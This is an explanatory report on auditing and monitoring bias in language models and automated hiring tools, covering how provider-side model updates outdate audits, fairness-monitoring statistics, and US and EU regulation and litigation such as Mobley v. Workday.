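The largest of these studies, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), tested how 16 models classify sentences about politicians, countries and companies rather than job applicants. It used three languages and four kinds of prompt. The researchers changed only the name in each sentence, and the rest of the sentence contained enough evidence for the right answer. For example, one sentence described a country whose funding claims collapsed when partners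 asked for verification, so the right label was "not credible" whichever country it named.

They measured how far each name moved the model's answer from the average for all names in the same sentence:

bias = (answer for this name − average answer) / standard deviation

On a scale where positive values are favourable, Sweden scored 0.62 and North Korea −1.26, averaged over the sentences and tasks. Models generally favoured Western countries and companies, left-wing and centrist politicians, and women politicians. Using Chinese or Russian made the biases smaller but didn't change their direction.

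The results also depended on the task. Israel averaged 0.15 across three tasks but scored −0.43 when models had to detect breaches of international law. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may partly reflect knowledge about the world rather than prejudice. But when a sentence already gives the answer, relying on the name is an error whether it stems from knowledge or prejudice.

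Instruction tuning reduced the bias but did not change its direction. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper gives the same two numbers, 0.432 for models without tuning and 0.346 for models with it, for both the average bias and the variation between languages, so one pair is probably a mistake.

Larger models had more bias than smaller ones (0.105 compared with 0.076), a small but statistically significant difference. Larger models also did worse in the results on dialect and word associations. They may learn more of the associations in their training text, including those that later training doesn't target. But size doesn't have the same effect on every measure. In Gao and colleagues' interview test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a racial gap of 3.0 points, while a later one with 70 billion parameters had no significant gap.

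The audit covered only models that anyone can download, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Commercial chatbots are usually both large and heavily tuned. Those two properties had opposite effects on bias in this audit, so its results can't predict how biased a given chatbot will be.

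## How new versions of language models change their biases and outdate audits

Even an audit of the right chatbot can go out of date. Most organisations don't run their own language model. Their software sends each request to a provider such as OpenAI or Google, through a connection called an API, and specifies which model should answer. But the provider decides which version of the model that name refers to, so a company's system can change even if the company keeps the same prompts, thresholds and staff.

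### Changes the customer does not make

A provider can keep a model but change how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or moving it to other hardware. It can also redirect requests from one model to another. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A provider can also retire a model, so customers have to pick a replacement.

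In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 services, each a particular model at a particular provider, to find out how often models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for the next word. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because providers process requests in batches and on different machines, so the researchers counted only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, about 42% of services would go a year without one, but the actual rate varied widely, and 19 OpenAI services showed no change.

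*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used a different method, found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Some changes are accidental, and the paper cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Neither this study nor the earlier one measured bias, so they show only how often an audit might go out of date.

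### The same audit three times

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a single bias audit over 13 months. The prompt told the model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, described a start-up with an AI tool for learning languages, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names, half of them female, came from six origin groups. Each founder had studied at an elite or a less prestigious university in the United States (Harvard or Utah), Britain (Oxford or Sussex) or China (Tsinghua or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Every model assessed each of the 216 founders 25 times.

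| Date | Models | Start-up pitches | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

By the second round, Google and Mistral had each retired one of the four original models, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name, which included a release date to mark it as a fixed version.

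Facchini measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average investments, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with origin groups compared with white Americans and universities with American ones:

| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
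| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The premium for an elite education fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Together, the nine effects changed more between the two Septembers than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change is certain. The drop in the elite premium is statistically significant if each request is treated as independent, but not if the test accounts for there being only 36 names. Each origin group has only six names, so a different response to one or two of them can look like a change towards the whole group.

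Almost the entire drop came from the American universities, according to a further breakdown that Facchini treats as exploratory. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629, while the British and Chinese premiums hardly changed. An auditor who reported only the average would have wrongly described a general decline.

The cause is unknown. The prompts were identical, so the change didn't come from the test. OpenAI may have altered how it ran the model or replaced the model behind the name. Facchini's program didn't record which model answered in 2025, so the model's identity can be inferred only from the code that sent the requests. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at OpenAI, but their study doesn't rule one out, because their monitoring covered only the first few months of Facchini's year and ignored small shifts.

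### What the successors did

Facchini also compared each original model with the one its provider offered a year later. The OpenAI models ran on the same day in September 2026, and the others a year apart:

| Models | Elite premium, euros | Elite premium, standardised | Female premium, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 to 24,987 | 0.37 to 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.7 Flash | 32,141 to 21,051 | 0.42 to 0.41 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
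| DeepSeek V3.1 to V4 Pro | 31,421 to 75,055 | 0.24 to 0.77 | 0.19 to 0.54 |
| Mistral Large, 2024 to 2025 version | 24,084 to 19,691 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

The overall pattern of effects differed significantly in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remains significant after correction for the number of tests. The change also depends on whether the premium is measured in euros or in standardised form. Mistral's premium shrank in euros but more than doubled in standardised form, because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's nearly doubled in euros but hardly changed in standardised form. The euro figures are the better guide to what founders would gain or lose, because founders receive euros.

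The new DeepSeek model was more biased than the old one in choosing which founders to fund, but less biased in how much it gave them. The old model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, while the new one funded about 91% and 57%. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount between the two groups fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An audit of only the funded founders would have shown a large improvement.

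A replacement can also invalidate an audit without being more biased. Suppose the call centre uses a language model to score applicants out of 10 and interviews everyone above 6. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 7.0 in group A and 6.8 in group B. The model selects 84% of group A and 79% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.94. Its successor scores everyone 1.5 points lower. The gap between the groups is still 0.2 points, but the selection rates are now 31% and 24%, and the ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule.

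### Which biases lasted

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch, across five providers. In October, Facchini tried six pitches on each of six models, and the premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations and significant in 33. The three combinations without a significant premium all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the bias is common to the whole class of models, but that an audit result applies only to the model tested on the date of the test.

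The first half of that conclusion follows partly from the study's design. Facchini chose the elite premium because it was large and common to all the models, so its survival is weak evidence about biases in general. Education isn't a protected trait, and an investor may have good reasons to value it. Facchini also wrote the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, but planned the six pitches for the October round before it began.

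The preference for female founders is more relevant to discrimination, and it too appeared in all 16 runs. It was often small. Nobody checked whether people read the names as intended, although the prompt also used matching pronouns. The effects of origin were much less stable. In 13 of the 16 runs, leaving out a single name could reverse at least one of them.

### How much changes in five weeks

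The October round included the original pitch, so it shows how much a model's results vary over a short time. Over five weeks, GPT-4.1's elite premium barely changed, while Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17. Both of those changes were larger than GPT-4.1's had been over a year.

Claude's change was statistically significant even after allowing for the small number of names. GPT-5.6 Sol's was not, and its premium had already differed between the first half (0.27) and second half (0.42) of the September run. One or both providers may have changed something, or the models may be erratic, and one repeat per model isn't enough to tell which. Having only one repeat also weakens the comparison for GPT-4.1. Its elite premium changed ten times as much in a year as in five weeks, but only because the five-week change happened to be 0.01. To recognise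 a real change, an auditor needs several repeats of the first audit, spread over days or weeks.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five model developers and Together AI:

| Company | Minimum notice stated for retiring a model | Notice given in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
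| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date for DeepSeek V3.1 |

In both cases that allowed a comparison, the provider gave half the notice it had stated. OpenAI's policy permits a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's community forum includes a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice". However, OpenAI is giving customers of GPT-5.1 the full six months, from October 2026 to April 2027, according to its shutdown list. People who use the ChatGPT app instead of the API can get much less notice. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) told them 15 days in advance that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the app.

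None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. Even a provider that promises to keep a named version fixed may still be free to change other parts of the system. Anthropic's promise, for example, excludes infrastructure, safety filters and default settings. Six months' notice would also be shorter than the year for which New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit.

Customers can't rely on the model name returned with each answer to reveal a change. In 2026 Facchini recorded that name for every answer, and it always matched the name requested, including when Claude's premium rose.

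### Biases that fell and came back

A provider's newest model isn't necessarily its fairest. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked 12 models to invent 20 "diverse user profiles" at a time until they had 10,000 from each. Every profile gave a name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, as well as a social class, education, occupation and main interest. The researchers measured how strongly each of the first four attributes was linked to each of the last four. A score of 0 means no link, and they call anything above 1 very high. Averaging their results by attribute gives this history for five OpenAI models:

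| Attribute | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Ethnicity | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Bias on three of the four attributes decreased up to GPT-4o, then rose above its GPT-3.5 level. For gender, the fourth attribute, the link with social class was weaker in GPT-5 than in GPT-3.5, but the link with occupation was slightly stronger.

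The score measures how predictable the profiles are, which isn't quite the same as prejudice. A model that reuses a small cast of characters will score high, because a name then predicts a job. The researchers removed exact duplicates but not near-copies. The score also doesn't distinguish associations that follow a stereotype from those that go against it. On average, GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models gave 3.7% of lesbian characters a job in IT, compared with 22% for GPT-5. That increase may raise the score, but it hardly follows an old stereotype.

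Size mattered about as much as generation. The small GPT-5 nano scored 0.71 overall, close to GPT-4, so a customer who moved from GPT-4o to "GPT-5" could have seen a large increase or almost none, depending on the model's size. The rebound doesn't extend to every task. In the interview test by Gao and colleagues, the newest OpenAI model showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Gender bias in image generators has also changed unevenly between versions. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used four generations of Stable Diffusion to generate images of people in 20 occupations. The share of men was 77% in the first two generations, 81% in the third and 70% in the fourth. The fourth generated more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80% to 88% in earlier generations.

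### Wording, noise and worn-out tests

Part of any difference between versions comes from the test itself. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men in generated images depended more on the wording of the request in newer models, with the typical spread between five wordings rising from 9.6 percentage points in the first generation to 13.3 in the fourth. But they made only 20 images per wording, and chance alone would produce a spread of about 9 points for an occupation shown as male 80% of the time. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording is therefore noise. The increase may still be real, because the two generations were about equally skewed overall and chance would produce similar spreads in both.

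Cao and colleagues repeated their test with an added instruction to avoid stereotypes. The instruction didn't significantly reduce the scores, but it changed the models' ranking. For the link between gender and occupation, the models' ranks under the two prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03). Someone who compares two versions with a single prompt may therefore misjudge which is fairer.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive versions from each of four lines of openly published models. They gave every version the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety, using three prompt wordings. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points from one version to the next, compared with the 2.2 points they estimated would come from chance. Nearly half of the moves (47.5%) were downwards.

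The 2.2 assumes that the three wordings are independent tests. If they were in effect one test repeated, and each version drew its own 200 questions, chance would produce about 4 points. The average is still double that, but the two fairness benchmarks behaved very differently:

| Model line | BBQ score, three versions | CrowS-Pairs score, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8, 56.3, 63.5 | 56.8, 56.2, 52.2 |
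| Qwen | 40.7, 65.0, 43.0 | 50.5, 58.3, 54.5 |
| Mistral | 49.7, 56.2, 61.3 | 52.5, 49.5, 55.3 |
| Gemma | 31.7, 30.3, 65.0 | 55.5, 51.2, 57.5 |

BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, and its scores moved by an average of 14.6 points. In CrowS-Pairs, the model chooses between two similar sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. Its scores moved by 4.5 points, little more than the stricter estimate of noise. The BBQ changes are real, but they don't reflect bias alone, because the score is the share of correct answers. A model can also lose points by misreading a question, or by answering that it can't tell when the text identifies the person.

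Benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because their questions spread online and end up in the training data of later models. A model that has memorised the answers looks fairer than it is. This could account for some of the gains in the study, which didn't check for it, but it can't explain the many declines. The study covered only models with up to 12 billion parameters and used altered forms of most of the benchmarks, so its figures don't apply directly to large commercial chatbots.

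### What an old audit is still good for

An old audit remains useful for deciding what to test. If models from several companies have favoured the same group for a year, the next version probably will too, and an auditor should look for that bias first. The old audit is a poor guide to the size of the bias, to small effects, and to whether the bias will affect who gets selected or how much they receive. Employers need those details to know whether a system passes a test such as the four-fifths rule.

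An organisation can avoid silent changes by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers, where the model changes only when the organisation decides. It then has to maintain the model itself and may have to accept a less capable one. If it buys access instead, it can at least keep the exact prompts, the model name, the dates and the raw answers from its audit. Facchini could rule out the prompt as the cause of GPT-4.1's change only because the files from 2025 still existed.

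## How bias is monitored after deployment and what the law requires

An organisation can tell that an audit is out of date only if it keeps measuring. Monitoring repeats the audit's measurements on real decisions, often enough to notice a new gap before it affects many people. Companies sell software that tracks a model's accuracy, and some of these products also track fairness. The software stores the model's inputs and predictions, recalculates the chosen measures at regular intervals and alerts the operator when one crosses a limit.

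### One round of monitoring

To monitor its screening model, the call centre would first choose its measures and groups. It could check selection rates every month, but predictive values only after a year. It should list the groups before looking at any results, and include combinations such as women over 50 and easily overlooked groups like the parents in Amsterdam.

For each application, the company then records the date, the job, the score, the threshold, the model's version and the recruiter's final decision, and later adds the supervisor's rating. It stores the recruiter's decision separately from the software's recommendation because either could cause a gap in interviews. It may also interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model rejected, to get outcomes for them too.

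Each month, the company computes the gaps between groups for each job, because a total for all jobs can hide severe disparities, as it did at pymetrics. It raises an alarm if a gap is large enough to matter (an impact ratio below 0.8, for example) and unlikely to be due to chance. The alarm has to depend on the gap itself, because other measures can miss a change in it. In the veterans' hospital study, the alarm depended only on overall calibration, so it gave no warning when the gap between men and women grew.

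A company can find the cause of an alarm more easily if it runs the same few hundred old applications through the system every month. If their scores change, somebody has changed the model or the software around it. If their scores stay the same but the gap has grown, the change came from the applicants or the recruiters. The company can then compare this year's applicants with last year's, group by group.

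Depending on the cause, the company might restore the previous version, change the threshold, retrain the model or stop using it. If it keeps using a model, it should measure the results for every group again, including those the correction wasn't meant to affect.

### FairCanary

Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022) built FairCanary, an early tool for monitoring fairness, to run on top of existing monitoring software. The developer lists the groups, identifies the features that show who belongs to them and sets the limits that trigger an alarm. FairCanary then compares the groups' scores at regular intervals.

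It compares whole distributions of scores because a result at one cut-off can mislead. In an example from the paper, about 95% of each of two groups get a positive prediction when the cut-off is 10, so the model satisfies demographic parity. When the cut-off is 8, the shares are 60% and 90%. FairCanary avoids choosing a cut-off by sorting each group's scores from lowest to highest and dividing them into equal bins, such as tenths. For each bin b, it calculates

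QDD = average score of group A in bin b − average score of group B in bin b

QDD stands for quantile demographic disparity. If the top tenth of group A averages 0.80 and the top tenth of group B averages 0.64, the QDD for that bin is 0.16.

FairCanary also shows which features the gap comes from. Monitoring software often splits each score into contributions from the individual features, and FairCanary averages these contributions within each group. If experience of phone work adds an average of 0.15 to the scores in group A's top tenth and 0.04 in group B's, it accounts for 0.11 of the 0.16 gap. Reusing these contributions was about ten times faster than an earlier method that calculated them from scratch.

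QDD doesn't require outcomes, so an operator can use it immediately, but it can't distinguish bias from a real difference between groups. Ghosh and colleagues treat diverging scores as a sign of unfairness, but in the earlier hospital example, group A's scores rose because twice as many of its members were ill. QDD can also miss bias, since a model trained on a biased label may show a small, steady gap while it misses many ill people in one group. The published case study used synthetic data, so it doesn't show how often the alarms would be right in practice.

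Later methods improve different parts of this design. Singh and colleagues' method searches for badly affected subgroups that the developer may not have thought to list. Others replace the developer's fixed limit with a statistical test that accounts for repeated checks.

### When nobody recorded people's groups

Many organisations, like pymetrics, don't know the race of most of their applicants. An auditor can estimate it from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial mix of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, so the odds that a person with that surname is Black are 1 to 1. If 3% of a city's Black residents and 1% of its white residents live in the person's district, the odds become 3 to 1, a 75% probability that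 the person is Black. The calculation assumes that, within each race, surname and district are unrelated.

Random mistakes in these estimates of group membership make gaps look smaller. Suppose a company selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, which are equally large. The impact ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. If the auditor assigns a random 20% of each group to the other, the measured rates are 47.6% and 40.4%. The ratio is then 0.85, and the company appears to pass.

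Mistakes that aren't random can instead make the measured gap larger than the true one. Suppose 60% of group B live in districts where most people belong to their group, and the company selects 30% of them. It selects 50% of the rest of group B and 50% of group A. Group B's overall rate is therefore 38%, 12 percentage points below group A's. An auditor who relies on addresses would count only the first part of group B as group B and everyone else as group A, and would measure rates of 30% and 50%, a gap of 20 points.

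An auditor can find out which kind of error they are making by asking a random sample of people which demographic group they belong to and comparing the answers with the estimates. Self-reported data are better than estimates, but job applicants may refuse to share this information with a company that is deciding whether to hire them. One solution is for a separate organisation to hold the answers and report only totals.

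### When outcomes arrive late or never

Asking applicants about their group doesn't help with missing outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan show how to estimate some fairness measures without new outcomes, if only the base rates have changed. Since the true and false positive rates then stay the same, the hospital can rearrange the selection-rate formula to find the new base rate:

π = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

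In the earlier example, the model flagged 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. When the illness spread in group A, the share flagged rose from 32% to 44%. The hospital can use the formula to calculate that (0.44 − 0.20)/0.60 = 40% of the group is ill, which is the true share, without having diagnosed anybody. It can then calculate the new predictive value and the number of ill people the model misses.

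The method fails if the features of ill or healthy people have changed as well. Suppose the base rate in group A is still 20%, but doctors now record more minor complaints, so the model flags 30% of healthy patients instead of 20%, and 40% of the group overall. The formula gives a base rate of 33% and a predictive value of 67%, when the true figures are 20% and 40%. The hospital would conclude that flags had become more reliable when they had become less reliable. The method also can't detect a new gap in equalized odds, because it assumes the error rates are unchanged. The veterans' hospital study found that error rates drift in practice.

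A hospital can partly check the assumption by looking at the whole range of scores. If only the base rate has changed, each group's new scores should be a mixture of its old scores for ill and healthy patients, in some proportion. If no proportion fits, something else has changed. A good fit supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, so the hospital should still have experts diagnose a small sample.

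The estimate also magnifies errors more when the model is weaker. When TPR − FPR is 0.6, an error of 1 percentage point in the selection rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in the base rate. When TPR − FPR is 0.2, it becomes 5 points. Asiaee and Aryan found that 500 people per group without recorded outcomes were enough in their experiments. On resampled census data, new thresholds based on the estimates cut the gap in selection rates from 18.9 points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

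For demographic parity, though, the estimates add little. On simulated data, the full method left a gap of 2.0 points, while simply adjusting the thresholds until selection rates matched left a gap of 2.3. An auditor can observe selection rates directly, so the estimates are more useful for tracking accuracy and predictive values.

### How many people a check needs

Even with complete records, a small group may have too few members for an auditor to detect a gap. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its model detects an illness less often in group B than in group A. The number of ill people it needs from each group is roughly

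n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true positive rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (its power). For rates of 80% and 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475/0.0025, or about 1,090 ill people per group. If 2% of people have the illness, the hospital has to screen about 54,500 people from each group.

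A hospital that screens 500 people from group B each month would need about nine years to detect the gap, and would probably have replaced the model by then. If it has enough group A patients that chance hardly affects their rate, it needs about 590 cases from group B, which would still take almost five years. A larger gap, such as 80% versus 70%, can be detected with 290 cases per group.

Comparing selection rates requires far fewer people because everyone counts, whether or not they are ill. The hospital could detect a difference between 32% and 27% with about 1,300 people per group. This is one reason audits often measure selection rates, even when error rates would better measure the harm. Combining data from several years or hospitals gives larger samples, but it also averages out the changes that monitoring is supposed to detect.

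### Frequent checks and false alarms

If a hospital tests new data at the 5% level every month and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it tests ten independent gaps every month, a false alarm is almost certain, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

The hospital could use a stricter significance level for each test, such as 5% divided by 12. But it would then have to set the number of tests in advance and could not add one if it became suspicious. Sequential tests limit the total chance of a false alarm however often the auditor checks the data.

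*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies such tests to fairness. In a simple version, an auditor pairs each ill patient from group A with one from group B and keeps only the pairs in which the model flagged exactly one patient. If the true positive rates are equal, the flagged patient in each of these pairs is equally likely to come from either group. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and, for each pair, bets 20% of the current total that the flagged patient is from group A. The total grows by a fifth if the bet is right and shrinks by a fifth if it is wrong.

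If the model treats the groups equally, the expected amount stays at $1 however long the betting continues. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in twenty, because a higher chance would push the expected amount above $1. The auditor raises the alarm at $20. To detect a gap in either direction, the auditor can put half of the original dollar on each group.

The bet on group A takes about 95 pairs of ill patients to reach $20 when the true positive rates are 80% and 60%, and about 1,000 pairs when they are 80% and 75%, so a sequential test still needs a lot of data when the gap is small. It can also be slow to detect bias that appears late. After 200 bets on a fair model, the auditor typically has about two cents left and has to win back the lost money before the alarm can sound. Starting a new bet every few months with part of the original dollar reduces this delay.

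### New York City's yearly audit

The best-known audit law is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but not by age or disability. They may combine data from several employers and may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

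The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But the figure might help a rejected candidate sue, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

Few employers appear to comply with the law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

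Fines can reach $1,500 a day per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller found that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

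### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act covers more of the process than New York's law. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for bias, keep records and monitor the systems after release, and organisations that use the systems must monitor them too. If a system continues to learn after its release, the developer must limit the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become future inputs.

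The Act also addresses missing group data by letting developers process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. But the Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap, so a developer still has to choose between conflicting measures.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, notes that the EU has delayed them to December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

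### Colorado, California and Connecticut

Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and carry out yearly impact assessments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, arguing that it compelled speech. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, and in April 2026 a judge suspended enforcement, as Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* describes. The legislature then passed a narrower law, which applies from January 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops both the duty of care and the yearly assessments.

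The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead relies on informing people. An organisation must tell people when it uses an automated system for important decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can ask which version of the system it used, correct wrong data and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not default to the system's output. This is a demanding standard, because people in the hiring experiment described earlier closely followed biased recommendations.

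The law also requires developers to notify the organisations that use their systems of any update likely to have a material effect on the results, and to keep version records for three years. An employer would then know when to repeat an audit, though the law doesn't require one. The duty applies only to systems that the developer sold, marketed or configured for such decisions, so it may not cover the provider of a general chatbot that an employer chooses to use for screening CVs.

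Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises this limit and the law's many exemptions. Existing discrimination law still applies. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary for the legislature, explains that developers and users share liability for discrimination according to their relative fault. A developer isn't liable if a customer used the system in a way the developer had not intended or advertised.

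California also relies on its existing discrimination law. State regulators have made clear that it applies fully to automated hiring, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Rules in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The rules don't require bias tests, but a court can consider whether an employer ran any and how good they were. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't cite their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

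### Federal policy on unequal effects

In the United States, a hiring practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, known as disparate impact, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The federal government has moved away from enforcing this rule. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, and in a June 2026 opinion the Justice Department attacked the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

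However, neither document repeals the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment part of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so applicants can still sue employers themselves, and states can enforce their own laws. Private lawsuits therefore matter more, and the largest one over AI hiring is against the software company Workday.

### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, often within minutes of applying. He and three plaintiffs who have since joined him allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools evaluate only qualifications and its customers make the hiring decisions.

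The court has so far decided which claims against Workday can proceed, not whether they are true. The ruling that matters most to software vendors is that Workday isn't an employment agency but may be liable as an agent (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The court found it plausible that Workday's customers had handed over to it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

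News reports in June 2026 about a "California lawsuit" refer to this case. Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California law, even over jobs in other states, because they allege that Workday runs its screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday could be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

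The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

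The case has run into the same obstacles as monitoring. By Workday's account, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. The applicants' records belong to Workday's customers, and the court declined to make Workday produce them. According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software. That figure doesn't show how many people Workday's AI features rejected, and the November filings don't give that number.

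A separate suit, Kistler v. Eightfold AI, concerns disclosure rather than bias. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs accuse the hiring platform Eightfold of compiling data on applicants without the disclosures that credit-reporting law requires. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a credit-reporting agency, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. If the plaintiffs won, applicants might gain the right to see and dispute the information behind their scores.

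### For and against mandatory audits

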